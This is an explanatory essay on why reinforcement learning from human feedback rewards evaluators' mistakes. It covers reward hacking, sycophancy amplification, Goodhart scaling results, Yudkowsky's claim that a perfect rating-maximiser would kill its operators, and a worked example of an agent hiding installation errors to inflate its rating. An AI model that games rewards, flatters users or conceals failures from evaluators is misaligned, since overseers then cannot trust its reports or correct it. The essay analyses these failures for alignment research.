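# Why training on an imperfect evaluator's ratings rewards the evaluator's mistakes, and how far this holds for human graders

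## The argument and the terms it uses

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, an evaluator scores the result, and a training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The evaluator may be a game's points counter, a set of software tests or a person. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions, which for a language model are the words it produces.

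Designers pick an evaluator because its scores usually track what they want. But if a person gives high marks to a certain kind of bad work, training makes that work more common, by the same mechanism that makes good work more common. Most of the disagreement is about how large the evaluator's errors are, whether the system produces work that benefits from them during training, and what sort of system results.

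### How scores train a policy

One of the oldest update rules, from an algorithm called REINFORCE, shows the mechanism. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives it as

change in the policy's parameters = α(r − b)e

Here r is the reward for the behaviour just produced, b is a baseline such as the average reward of other attempts, α is a step size, and e is the direction of adjustment that makes this behaviour more likely. The behaviour becomes more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if its reward is below. The formula doesn't include the reason for a score, so an undeserved 9 has the same effect as a deserved one.

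People score slowly, and a training run can call for thousands of hours of behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round the cost by asking people about a small sample and training a second network to predict their answers. The method is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A policy plays an Atari game, say, or moves a simulated robot. A person watches pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better of each pair. The second network, the reward model, learns to assign every clip a number r that accounts for these choices, on the assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) that

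probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where e is now the ordinary mathematical constant. Equal rewards mean even odds, and a gap of 1 means that people choose the better clip about 73% of the time. The policy trains on the reward model's numbers, and its new behaviour supplies new clips to compare. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policies did.

Training on an evaluator's ratings is attractive because many things are easier to judge than to define. OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring formula for the same task by hand, and the resulting flip was much less elegant.

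Lambert describes a three-step recipe for training language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Engineers first train a model to answer questions in a conversational format. They then collect human comparisons of answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the first model, now called the policy, to score well on the reward model. Many recipes subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence. A light penalty means strong optimisation pressure, because high scores then matter more than staying close to the starting policy. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers instead of a person rating them.

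### Value, rating and prediction

Any behaviour in this process has an intended value, which is how good it is by the designers' standard; a human rating, which is the score or preference a person gives after looking at it; and a predicted rating, which is the number the policy trains on. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) calls these the oracle reward, the human reward and the proxy human reward, and explains why they differ. Establishing the oracle reward typically takes experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training. Human ratings come from people in a hurry, who rely on shortcuts, overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The proxy is an inexpensive imitation of those ratings and has the same weaknesses.

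The total error in the training signal splits accordingly:

prediction − value = (prediction − rating) + (rating − value)

A policy can gain reward from either bracketed term. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy gains reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended value. Only the second term, rating minus value, is a person's mistake, and "evaluator error" refers to that term from here on.

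A reward model's predictions can differ from the evaluator's ratings even when the evaluator makes no mistakes. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training. The policy for Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so volleys went on indefinitely. The comparisons came from a program with access to the game's true reward, so human error played no part. The reward model had no data from the situations that the later policy reached. Collecting new comparisons during training fixes this, because an evaluator who sees an endless volley can mark it down.

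They do much less about evaluator error, where a person sees the bad behaviour and approves of it. OpenAI's researchers conceded in the same post that their algorithm performs only as well as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct, and mentioned a simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Wen and colleagues consider this gap more harmful than the other, because a person who recognises a bad output can at least reject it. They also consider it harder to exploit. The policy trains on the reward model's predictions of human ratings, so a trick must both raise the predicted rating and fool people.

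### Where the signal is strongest

Suppose a policy produces four answers to one request, and a person rates each out of 10. The numbers are invented. The last two columns give r − b, the push each answer receives, where the baseline b is the average reward of the other three answers (Lambert calls this version "leave one out").

| Behaviour | Intended value | Human rating | Evaluator error | Push if value were the reward | Push when the rating is the reward |
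|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing failure | 1 | 9 | +8 | −5.3 | +4.0 |
| Honest success | 8 | 8 | 0 | +4.0 | +2.7 |
| Success that is hard to follow | 9 | 5 | −4 | +5.3 | −1.3 |
| Obvious failure | 2 | 2 | 0 | −4.0 | −5.3 |

The convincing failure gets the largest upward push of the four, although it is the worst answer. An evaluator's mistakes receive "maximal signal" in the sense that the upward push is strongest for the behaviour the evaluator rates highest, whether or not it deserves the rating. The best answer becomes less likely because the rater could not follow it.

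At first, honest successes also become more likely. But once the policy produces mostly honest successes and convincing failures, the average rating is between 8 and 9, so an honest success, rated 8, is below average.

An error matters only through what it does to the comparison. A rater who added two points to every answer would raise every baseline by two and change nothing. Nor does a large error always decide the outcome: at a rating of 7 the convincing failure would still be overrated by six points, and the honest success would beat it. The failure F outscores the success S exactly when

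error(F) − error(S) > value(S) − value(F)

which in the table is 8 > 7.

### Random and systematic error

Some rating errors average out over many comparisons. When fitting their reward model, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, if attentive raters would all prefer the same clip, the actual ratings would split about 95 to 5 in its favor. Most ratings still favor the better clip, so with enough comparisons the reward model learns the right order.

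A systematic error recurs with a recognisable kind of behaviour, so averaging over more ratings does not remove it. If 70% of raters prefer the convincing failure to the honest success, ten thousand comparisons will estimate that 70% more precisely than ten would, and the Bradley–Terry formula will give the failure a reward about 0.85 higher than the success.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a result of this kind for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. They assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can fit any pattern of scores, so noise and limited data play no part in the result. They average the raters' log-odds of preferring agreement over every pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one. If raters' choices fit the assumed formula, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when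 that figure is positive. A simple majority for agreement is not enough, because a few pairs in which raters overwhelmingly prefer the correction can outweigh many narrow wins for agreement. Training against the reward can then amplify the preference for agreement that came from the comparisons.

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters would favor answers that agree with the user. Such answers may feel more supportive, or the rater may share the user's misconception. They conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also grades the answers.

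They also measured the tilt in publicly available reward models, using questions in which the user suggests or insists on a mistaken view. For each question they scored 64 answers written to agree with the user and 64 written to correct the user. The agreeing answers earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions, while the corrections did so on the majority. Because they tested finished reward models, the results don't show how much of the tilt came from the raters and how much from the models' own errors.

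### The premises

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. The policy's reward is a person's rating, or a reward model's prediction of that rating.
2. People's ratings contain systematic errors, some of which put the rating above the intended value.
3. A reward model that predicts the ratings accurately predicts these errors too.
4. Some behaviour within the policy's reach triggers such an error strongly enough to outscore the behaviour the designers wanted.
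5. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, whatever the reason for the score.
6. In the course of training the policy produces some of this overrated behaviour, so there is something to reinforce.

The conclusion is that training makes the overrated behaviour more common, at the expense of the behaviour the designers wanted.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, gave a shorter and much more drastic version of the argument in 2022, as item 20 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". The item also appears in the revised text on the institute's site, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. In his version, the raters' errors are not careless but "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so a learner that models their feedback faithfully has to include the errors. The best predictive theory of the ratings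 is a psychological one, which correctly predicts higher scores for the cases that lead people into error. He calls this a fact about the environment, not the optimiser, so a better learning algorithm would not help, because it would only describe the errors more exactly. He concludes that, in the extreme case where a system perfectly learned and perfectly maximised what human operators reward, it would kill them.

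*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (Tyre and Wentworth, 2023) is a dialogue about this argument. Eli Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. John Wentworth answers that "bias" is a misleading word for the problem. He says a small error everywhere would be harmless, but human ratings are wildly wrong in many regions. Tyre is not convinced that only wild errors matter. When he was 20, he tried to maximise the number of pages he read per day and drifted towards light books, even though the measure seemed to him merely imperfect rather than wildly wrong.

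The inequality above supports Wentworth. When a worse option outscores a better one, the value lost is always smaller than the difference between the two errors, so small errors everywhere can cause only small losses. If Tyre ended up with very little of what he cared about, page counts must have been far off for light books. Whether human ratings are that far off, and for which behaviour, is an empirical question.

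### Three claims

Item 20 concerns what happens if something maximises ratings. Wentworth points out that the item could be true and developers could still train a system on labelled examples of happy and unhappy people, ask it for more happy people, and get what they meant. Yudkowsky does not expect that outcome, but he gives his reasons in other items on his list. People who discuss the argument often treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence.

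The optimum claim is that the highest-rated behaviour is one the evaluator overrates. It rests on premises 1 to 4 and can be tested without any training. Researchers can collect or search for a wide range of behaviour, have people rate it, and compare the ratings with a better standard. The search may miss the worst cases, and for some qualities a better standard is hard to find. Wentworth gives the example of happiness, where people's reports during an activity match poorly with what they remember afterwards.

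The learning claim is that training finds overrated behaviour and reinforces it. This depends on the starting policy, the length of training and the penalty for moving away from that policy, so the evidence has to come from training runs in which both ratings and intended value are measured before and after. The optimum claim can hold without the learning claim if the policy never produces the overrated behaviour during training. The learning claim can also hold when the optimum claim fails. If the convincing failure in the table were rated 7, it would no longer have the highest rating, but it would still be above its baseline and receive a push of +2.

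The aim claim is that the trained system comes to pursue ratings themselves instead of what they were meant to measure. Failures that become more convincing after training would not establish this, since a policy can pick up a habit of confident prose without representing raters at all. Better evidence would come from the system's internal workings, or from new situations in which seeking high ratings and doing good work lead to different actions. Wentworth thinks the claim is likely true of capable systems, because pursuing ratings is rewarded more wherever ratings and intended value differ during training. Tyre objects that training also reinforces a lot of plainly good conduct, and that early in training a system has no detailed model of the rating process to pursue. Even with perfect raters, Wentworth notes, the training data could not determine which of the two the system had come to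 pursue, because ratings and intended value would agree throughout training.

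## What follows mathematically from selecting on a score that contains errors

Write the score of a behaviour as its value plus an error:

S = V + E

The score S may be a person's rating or a reward model's prediction of that rating. If it is a prediction, the error E includes both the person's mistakes and the reward model's, but the algebra is the same. Selecting behaviour for a high S selects for both high true value V and high E. How much each rises depends on how large the errors can get and whether they occur on good or bad behaviour.

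### Errors with a known limit

Suppose the error never exceeds e in either direction, for any behaviour the policy could produce. Let B be the best behaviour and T the one with the top score. Then

V(T) ≥ S(T) − e, because the error on T is at most e

S(T) ≥ S(B), because T has the top score

S(B) ≥ V(B) − e, because the error on B is at least −e

and together these give V(T) ≥ V(B) − 2e. The top-scoring behaviour is at most 2e worse than the best one. The loss can be that large: if the evaluator underrates the best behaviour by e and overrates something 2e worse by e, the two tie.

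The bound is useful only if e is small compared with the differences in value that matter. In the earlier table of four answers, the largest error was 8, so the bound permits a loss of 16 points on a ten-point scale.

The limit also has to hold for every behaviour, not just on average. A scorer could be exact on 999,999 answers out of a million and rate the last one 100 points too high. Its average error would be only 0.0001, but if the correct scores are on a ten-point scale, the last answer would still rank first. A test on a few thousand ordinary answers would almost certainly miss that error.

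Ruling out any loss is much harder than limiting it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems about this that Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022. A score is unhackable if no change of policy raises the average score while lowering the average value. If a policy can set the probabilities of its actions freely, a score is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as value does or rates them all the same. If the policy has to come from a finite list, then under a mild condition an unhackable score of neither kind always exists. The theorems don't quantify the loss or imply that training would make the harmful change.

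### The best of a hundred

Best-of-N means drawing N outputs from the starting policy and keeping the one with the highest score. It is a convenient model of selection because N measures the optimisation pressure, although it involves no training.

Suppose that value and error vary independently across the outputs, each with a normal distribution around zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case:

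average V at score s = s × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

A high score divides between value and error in proportion to their variances. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so we can calculate the expected value and error of the best-of-100 winner. In the table, value has a standard deviation of 1.

| Standard deviation of the error | Correlation of error with value | Winner's score | Winner's value | Winner's error |
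|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 0 | 7.93 | 0.79 | 7.14 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 6.63 | −0.47 | 7.11 |

When value and error have equal variances, the score has a standard deviation of √2. The winner scores 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55, and half of that is value. When the error has a standard deviation of 3, value makes up only a tenth of the winning score. Anyone who trusted the score would expect an answer 7.9 points better than average and get one 0.8 points better.

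A value of 0.8 is still an improvement, and best-of-10,000 under the same conditions raises the winner's value to 1.22 and its error to 11. So when errors are independent and normally distributed, part of the selection pressure always goes into finding overrated outputs, but value keeps rising with more selection.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If cov is the covariance between value and error, the formula becomes

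average V at score s = s × (var(V) + cov) / (var(V) + var(E) + 2cov)

Selection now lowers value if the covariance is below −var(V), as in the last row of the table. The covariance there is −1.5, so an answer that is one point worse has an error 1.5 points higher on average. Worse answers therefore tend to score higher, and the winner is on average worse than a random draw.

A modest sample of the starting policy's ordinary outputs would expose an evaluator that bad. The numerator, var(V) + cov, is the covariance between value and score, so it is negative only if high scores already go with low value among those outputs. With normal distributions, a score that is positively correlated with value among ordinary outputs can't be negatively correlated with it among the best-scoring ones, though it does become less informative there. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that as the cutoff gets high enough,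 the correlation between score and value among the outputs above it shrinks towards zero, even while their average value keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues did see value rise and then fall in experiments covered in a later section. They concluded that either the errors did not follow the distribution in their formula or something other than independent noise was involved.

For purely random error the normal model seems to do rather well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the values of possible responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and suppose that the only information about them comes from M comparisons, which may be noisy. They prove that no policy can then beat the starting policy by more than either of two limits:

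σ√(2K) and σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

Here K is the KL divergence from the starting policy and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The limit set by K applies even to a perfect score. The standard formula log N − (N − 1)/N gives best-of-100 a KL divergence of 3.6 nats (units based on natural logarithms), which allows a gain of at most 2.69. The gain in the first row of the table, 2.51, is close to that limit. The limit set by the amount of data grows extremely slowly, since doubling it requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power.

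They tested this with a large reward model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best value selection could reach closely followed the square root of log M, and the pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the judge's choices. They left human preferences for future work. Their judge also defines what counts as value, so it makes no systematic errors. The limit they measured would therefore remain even if human raters had no biases.

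### Rare and very large errors

Suppose a scorer is exact except that one answer in a thousand, good or bad, contains a trick that adds 100 points to its score. A batch of 100 answers usually contains no trick, and the true value of the top-scoring answer averages about 2.3. In a batch of 1,000, a trick answer turns up 63% of the time and gets the top score whenever it does, so the average value drops to about 1.4. A batch of 10,000 contains about ten trick answers, and the best of those ten gets the top score, so the average recovers slightly, to about 1.5. With an exact scorer, the average for a batch of 10,000 would have been 3.85.

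The recovery happens because the trick adds a fixed amount to the score, so once all the leading answers contain it, their ranking depends on their value. If there is always a rarer and larger error to find, the ranking may never come to depend on value.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. For a normal distribution, exceeding 5 standard deviations is about a hundred times rarer than exceeding 4. If the probability of exceeding x is instead proportional to 1/x³, going from 4 to 5 only halves it. When value and error are both normal, a very high score most likely comes from some of each, but when the error is heavy-tailed, it most likely comes from a single enormous error.

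Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyse keeping only the outputs that score above a threshold and raising that threshold indefinitely. They prove that the average value of the remaining outputs returns to that of the starting policy if error and value are independent, the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than the one above), and very high values are sufficiently rarer than very high errors. If error and value are still independent but the error has tails lighter than any exponential and value has no upper limit, the average value grows without bound.

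In the outcome they call catastrophic, selection doesn't improve the outputs, but it doesn't make them worse either. As long as error is independent of value, a better output is always at least as likely to clear the threshold as a worse one, so the outputs that remain are on average at least as good as those the policy started with.

A KL penalty doesn't necessarily solve the problem. It discourages a policy from moving far from its starting point, but it penalizes rare extreme behavior very little. Suppose that under the starting policy the probability of scoring above t is 1/t³. One output in a trillion then scores above 10,000. A new policy that produces such an output once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves as before, has an average score at least 10 points higher. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.02 nats, roughly a tenth of the divergence from picking the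 better of two answers.

In general, raising the probability of scores above t to c/t adds at least about c to the average score, and costs about

(c/t) × log(1 / original probability of scoring above t)

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the KL divergence doesn't shrink. Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as small as one likes. This part of their argument doesn't require independence. If value is light-tailed, such a policy has almost the same average value as the starting policy.

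Training doesn't necessarily find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues point out that many other policies also score highly, and that a bounded reward rules out the effect. They worry more about training runs that hold KL divergence at a fixed target. Such training can raise the average reward by making the policy's rare tricks more extreme, and letting the quality of ordinary answers slip loses less reward than using the tricks less often. A bounded reward also gives little protection if the bound is high. The 100-point trick is bounded, but it wiped out more than half of the possible gain at best-of-1,000.

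They also looked at the tails of the scores from two small, publicly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They used both models to score 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores on random strings and the larger model's scores on the chat texts looked approximately normal. The larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. A directed search for high-scoring strings also found nothing dramatic. Producing the best of them 1% of the time would require about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

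This is decent evidence that those two models don't have heavy-tailed errors on text a chat model would plausibly write. It is weaker evidence about other text, because the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings.

If error is light-tailed and independent of value, value should keep rising, so light tails don't explain the fall in value that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that error and value are not independent, and that outputs with very high errors may tend to be bad ones.

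Even an evaluator whose errors average zero at every level of value can cause trouble if some levels are harder to judge than others. Suppose he grades very good and very bad answers exactly but is erratic about anything within one standard deviation of average, where his errors have a standard deviation of 2. A very high score then almost always belongs to a middling answer that got lucky. As the threshold rises, average value settles near 1, the top of the middling range, instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues, who give this example, say that it settles at 0, but selection still favours the better answers within the middling range.)

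The outcome is worse if the largest errors occur on bad behaviour. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and shows that the tail of the error determines which form applies. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form in which value can't fall below zero and the error tends to be larger the closer value is to zero. As the selection threshold rises, the average value of the remaining outputs falls towards zero, the worst possible result. The convincing failure is an error of this type, because the rater misreads what is bad about it and rates it highly as a result.

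### How a tilt in the reward changes a policy

Shapira and colleagues work out what happens to one particular behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, when a policy trains against a reward that favours it. They consider a policy that maximises

average reward − (1/k) × KL divergence from the starting policy

where k is the optimisation pressure. The best policy for this objective has a simple form. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(kr), where r is the answer's reward, and divides by Z, the average of e^(kr) under the starting policy, so that the probabilities add up to one. It follows that, for any behaviour,

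frequency after − frequency before = cov(behaviour, e^(kr)) / Z

where "behaviour" is 1 if an answer shows it and 0 if not, and the covariance is over the starting policy's answers. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when that covariance is positive.

Suppose the starting policy agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user. At strength 1, training multiplies the weight of agreement by e, or about 2.72:

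0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7) = 0.54

At strength 3 the multiplier is e³, about 20, and agreement rises to 90%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 1 means that raters prefer the agreeing answer 73% of the time. So a policy can agree more often than raters prefer the agreeing answer.

The same formula shows why it matters whether value and error are independent. If the reward is V + E, then e^(kr) is e^(kV) × e^(kE). When V and E are independent and the averages are finite, the error factor cancels out, and average value is the same as a perfect score would give at the same strength. Independent error uses up KL divergence without pulling the policy towards worse answers. It lowered the winner's value in best-of-100 because N fixes the KL divergence there. This reasoning doesn't apply to heavy-tailed error, because the average of e^(kE) is then infinite.

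The reward gap comes from raters' choices between answers that agree and answers that correct. In the idealised case described earlier, where those choices fit the assumed formula, the average gap equals the raters' average log-odds of preferring the answer that agrees.

Real choices may not fit the formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of four answers for which the raters' average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, yet the best-fitting reward favours correction by 0.07. They also prove that agreement earns the higher average reward whenever the raters' average log-odds favour it by more than ε / (δ(1 − δ)). This holds when the raters' actual choice probabilities and the fitted ones all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and differ by ε on average. If δ is 10% and the average misfit is two percentage points, the log-odds have to exceed 0.22. For uniform preferences, that means raters choose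 agreement a little over 55% of the time.

The gap in average reward predicts the direction of change only when the selection strength k is small. As k grows, e^(kr) gives more and more weight to the highest rewards. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while four-fifths of the agreeing answers get 0 and the remaining fifth, which are more charming, get 4. Agreeing answers then average 0.8. At k = 0.1, their share falls just below its initial 30%, but at k = 1 it rises to 65%, nearly all of it from the charming fifth. A trial run at the lower strength would therefore have suggested that this reward discourages sycophancy.

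Best-of-N also strongly favors the highest-ranked answers. An answer at quantile u by reward beats the other N − 1 with probability u^(N−1). In best-of-100, an answer at the 99th percentile wins 37% of the time and one at the 95th wins less than 1% of the time. Agreement therefore becomes more common if it is over-represented among the highest-ranked answers, whatever its average reward. Unlike training against e^(kr), best-of-N uses only the ranking, so an answer already at the top gains nothing from a larger error.

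If the behaviour either occurs or doesn't, the size of the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its starting frequency. Shapira and colleagues infer that a policy that already gives the right answer, and almost never agrees with the false one, is nearly immune. This is true only under moderate pressure. With the same reward gap of 1, a starting frequency of 1% rises to 2.7% at strength 1 but to 17% at strength 3. The policy is completely safe from a behaviour only if its starting probability is zero, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

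As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The penalty is

(1/k) × log(average e^(kr) of agreeing answers / average e^(kr) of correcting answers)

or zero if that figure is negative. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0 the penalty is 1, which removes the gap and leaves agreement at 30%. In the example with the charming fifth it is 1.46 at strength 1, even though agreeing answers earn less on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, this penalty yields the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. It prevents an increase and doesn't touch the sycophancy that was there before.

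It also needs a detector that identifies agreement with a false belief during training. The detector is another imperfect scorer, and they warn that a policy may learn to exploit its errors. They did not test the penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward made best-of-N selection less sycophantic.

They tested whether a reward model's tilt predicts the effect of selection. Most of their questions came from two factual sets, with 1,000 and 817 items. The share of questions on which the reward tilted towards agreement was similar for three reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. They then split the questions by the direction of the tilt and ran best-of-N with a different language model writing the answers. Sycophancy increased with N on questions where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the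 others. That language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

The tilt came from another model's answers, so the experiment shows that it carries over from one writer to another. If it had come from the second model's own answers, part of this result would be true by definition. However, the tilt may not be purely about agreement. The researchers instructed the first model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, and the two instructions may have produced different writing styles, which reward models can favour regardless of content.

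### From these results to human evaluators

All the measurements in this section come from reward models, and human errors may be distributed differently. Scores learned from human judgments could still have heavy-tailed errors, even though a person who rates on a ten-point scale can't be wrong by a thousand points. Most reward models learn from comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns preferences into log-odds, which have no upper limit. If every rater prefers one answer to another, a score gap of 5 fits their choices well, and a gap of 50 fits even better.

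The assumption that errors are independent of quality is the least realistic one for a human evaluator, because how hard an answer is to judge is usually related to how good it is. This relationship can help, since a proof whose steps can all be checked is both better and easier to grade. It can also hurt, when an ambitious plan is harder to assess than a modest one or when a mistake is what makes an answer persuasive. The sign and size of the relationship among the highest-rated outputs matter more than the average error, but they are hard to estimate from ordinary outputs.

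The derivations also treat the error as a fixed property of each behaviour. But a person who has seen the same trick fifty times may start to mark it down. A person who sees only part of what a system did may give identical scores to very different behaviour (see the next section). The formula with e^(kr) describes the policy that maximises the objective exactly. Training a neural network only approximates that policy, and can end up far from it if the overrated answers are too rare to appear during training.

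## What an evaluator rewards when part of the behaviour is hidden

Even an evaluator with perfect judgement makes errors if she doesn't see everything the system did. A software assistant may run hundreds of commands while its user reads a short log. Two runs that leave the same log get the same rating, so if one run was better than the other, at least one rating is wrong. More expertise doesn't help, because the log doesn't show how the runs differed. The same problem arose with the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, because people watched it from a single camera angle.

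Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this situation mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They keep the usual assumptions about human feedback, including a single evaluator with fixed preferences, except that the evaluator sees only part of what happens.

### Ratings based on beliefs

A policy acts and produces a sequence of true states, s. The sequence has a return G(s), which is its total reward by the evaluator's own standard. An observation function O determines what she sees, O(s). She then forms beliefs about what happened, where B(s′ | o) is the probability she gives to the sequence s′ after seeing o. Her rating is the average return under those beliefs:

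G_obs(s) = sum over all s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

The evaluator chooses between two runs by the Bradley–Terry formula, using the returns she believes they had, G_obs, in place of their true returns, G. Standard RLHF fits the reward model as if she had seen everything. If a given state always looks the same to her, the reward model therefore learns G_obs, up to an added constant, from unlimited comparisons. The policy is then trained to maximise J_obs, the average of G_obs, when the designers wanted it to maximise J, the average of G. Direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a policy from comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same flaw.

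Lang and colleagues consider their model optimistic, because real people don't average returns over probabilities this carefully.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G_obs falls short. Call their averages over a policy's runs E⁺ and E⁻. Then

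J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Now compare the policy that earns the highest ratings with the policy that is actually best, and suppose that neither is optimal by the other's standard. The top-rated policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. Its E⁺ must therefore be higher, or its E⁻ lower, or both. Lang and colleagues name the two possibilities:

- Deceptive inflation means that E⁺ and J_obs are both higher than for the best policy. The evaluator overrates the policy's work by more, and the policy's ratings are higher.
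- Overjustification means that E⁻ and J are both lower than for the best policy. The evaluator underrates the work by less, but the policy gives up real value.

Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail. This leaves the adviser better informed but leaves no time to plan what comes next.

Here, a policy counts as deceptive if it produces false beliefs that go with higher ratings, whether or not it intends to. A proof of deceptive inflation is therefore no evidence for the aim claim.

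### An installation with the errors switched off

In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The evaluator reads a log. The agent can stop after the drivers, try CUDA with normal logging, or try it with error messages suppressed. Drivers alone are worth 1 point, and drivers plus CUDA are worth 11. A failed CUDA attempt lowers the total to −4, or to −5 if the agent hid the failure, because the evaluator dislikes concealment. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers.

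Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who sees a log that mentions only the drivers thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. She rates that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. A failure therefore gets −2 if it is hidden and −4 if it is visible.

The table compares this even-odds case with one in which CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

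| Policy | Even odds: true average | Even odds: rated average | Long shot: true average | Long shot: rated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

If the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure, hiding errors (deceptive inflation) earns a higher rating than the visible attempt. The visible attempt would earn the higher rating only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

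In the long shot she is that suspicious, and the result is overjustification. The best policy is to stop after the drivers, but stopping leaves the log she distrusts. The top-rated policy visibly makes an attempt that will probably fail. She rates that policy accurately, so the optimum claim, that the highest-rated behaviour is overrated, is false in this case. The ratings still select the wrong policy because she underrates a better one.

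On the long shot, hiding errors scores higher than stopping no matter what the evaluator believes about silent logs, so making her less suspicious wouldn't help. A failed attempt with its errors hidden leaves the same log as stopping, and a successful one visibly earns 11 points.

A second example has the same problem at every level of trust. The agent has to install Python and then NumPy, a numerical library. Normal logging reports only errors in the NumPy step, so a quiet success looks the same as skipping the step. Verbose logging proves success, but the evaluator would rather not read it. In this example, the NumPy installation succeeds half the time and verbose logging carries a one-point penalty. The ratings favour skipping NumPy if the evaluator, seeing no error, thinks success is more than 30% likely, and favour verbose logging if she thinks it is less likely. They never favour the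 best policy, installing NumPy with normal logging, because skipping it looks as good as a quiet success and never produces an error message.

Lang and colleagues also prove that no other way of choosing between observations would fix this in general. Suppose options b and c look identical, and c is the best but occasionally leads to a visibly different outcome, a. If the learned reward is higher for the observation that b and c share, b gets the highest reward because it produces that observation every time. If the learned reward is higher for a, a gets the highest reward.

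The exception, which they call unrealistic, is an evaluator who knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about it. In that case, J_obs equals J. At even odds, an evaluator who knew that the agent always suppressed errors would read every silent log as a failure and give hiding an average of 3, below the 3.5 for a visible attempt. But such an evaluator could rate the policy without looking at any logs.

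### What feedback leaves undetermined

Standard RLHF treats a rating of the log as a rating of what happened. Designers could try to correct for this. Suppose they know exactly what the evaluator believes after every possible observation, and have unlimited comparisons. Lang and colleagues prove that the feedback still fixes the return function only up to a constant and an "ambiguity", written

ker B ∩ im Γ

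The first part, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever she observes. The second, im Γ, contains the changes that designers could produce by assigning rewards to individual states. A change in both has no effect on the feedback.

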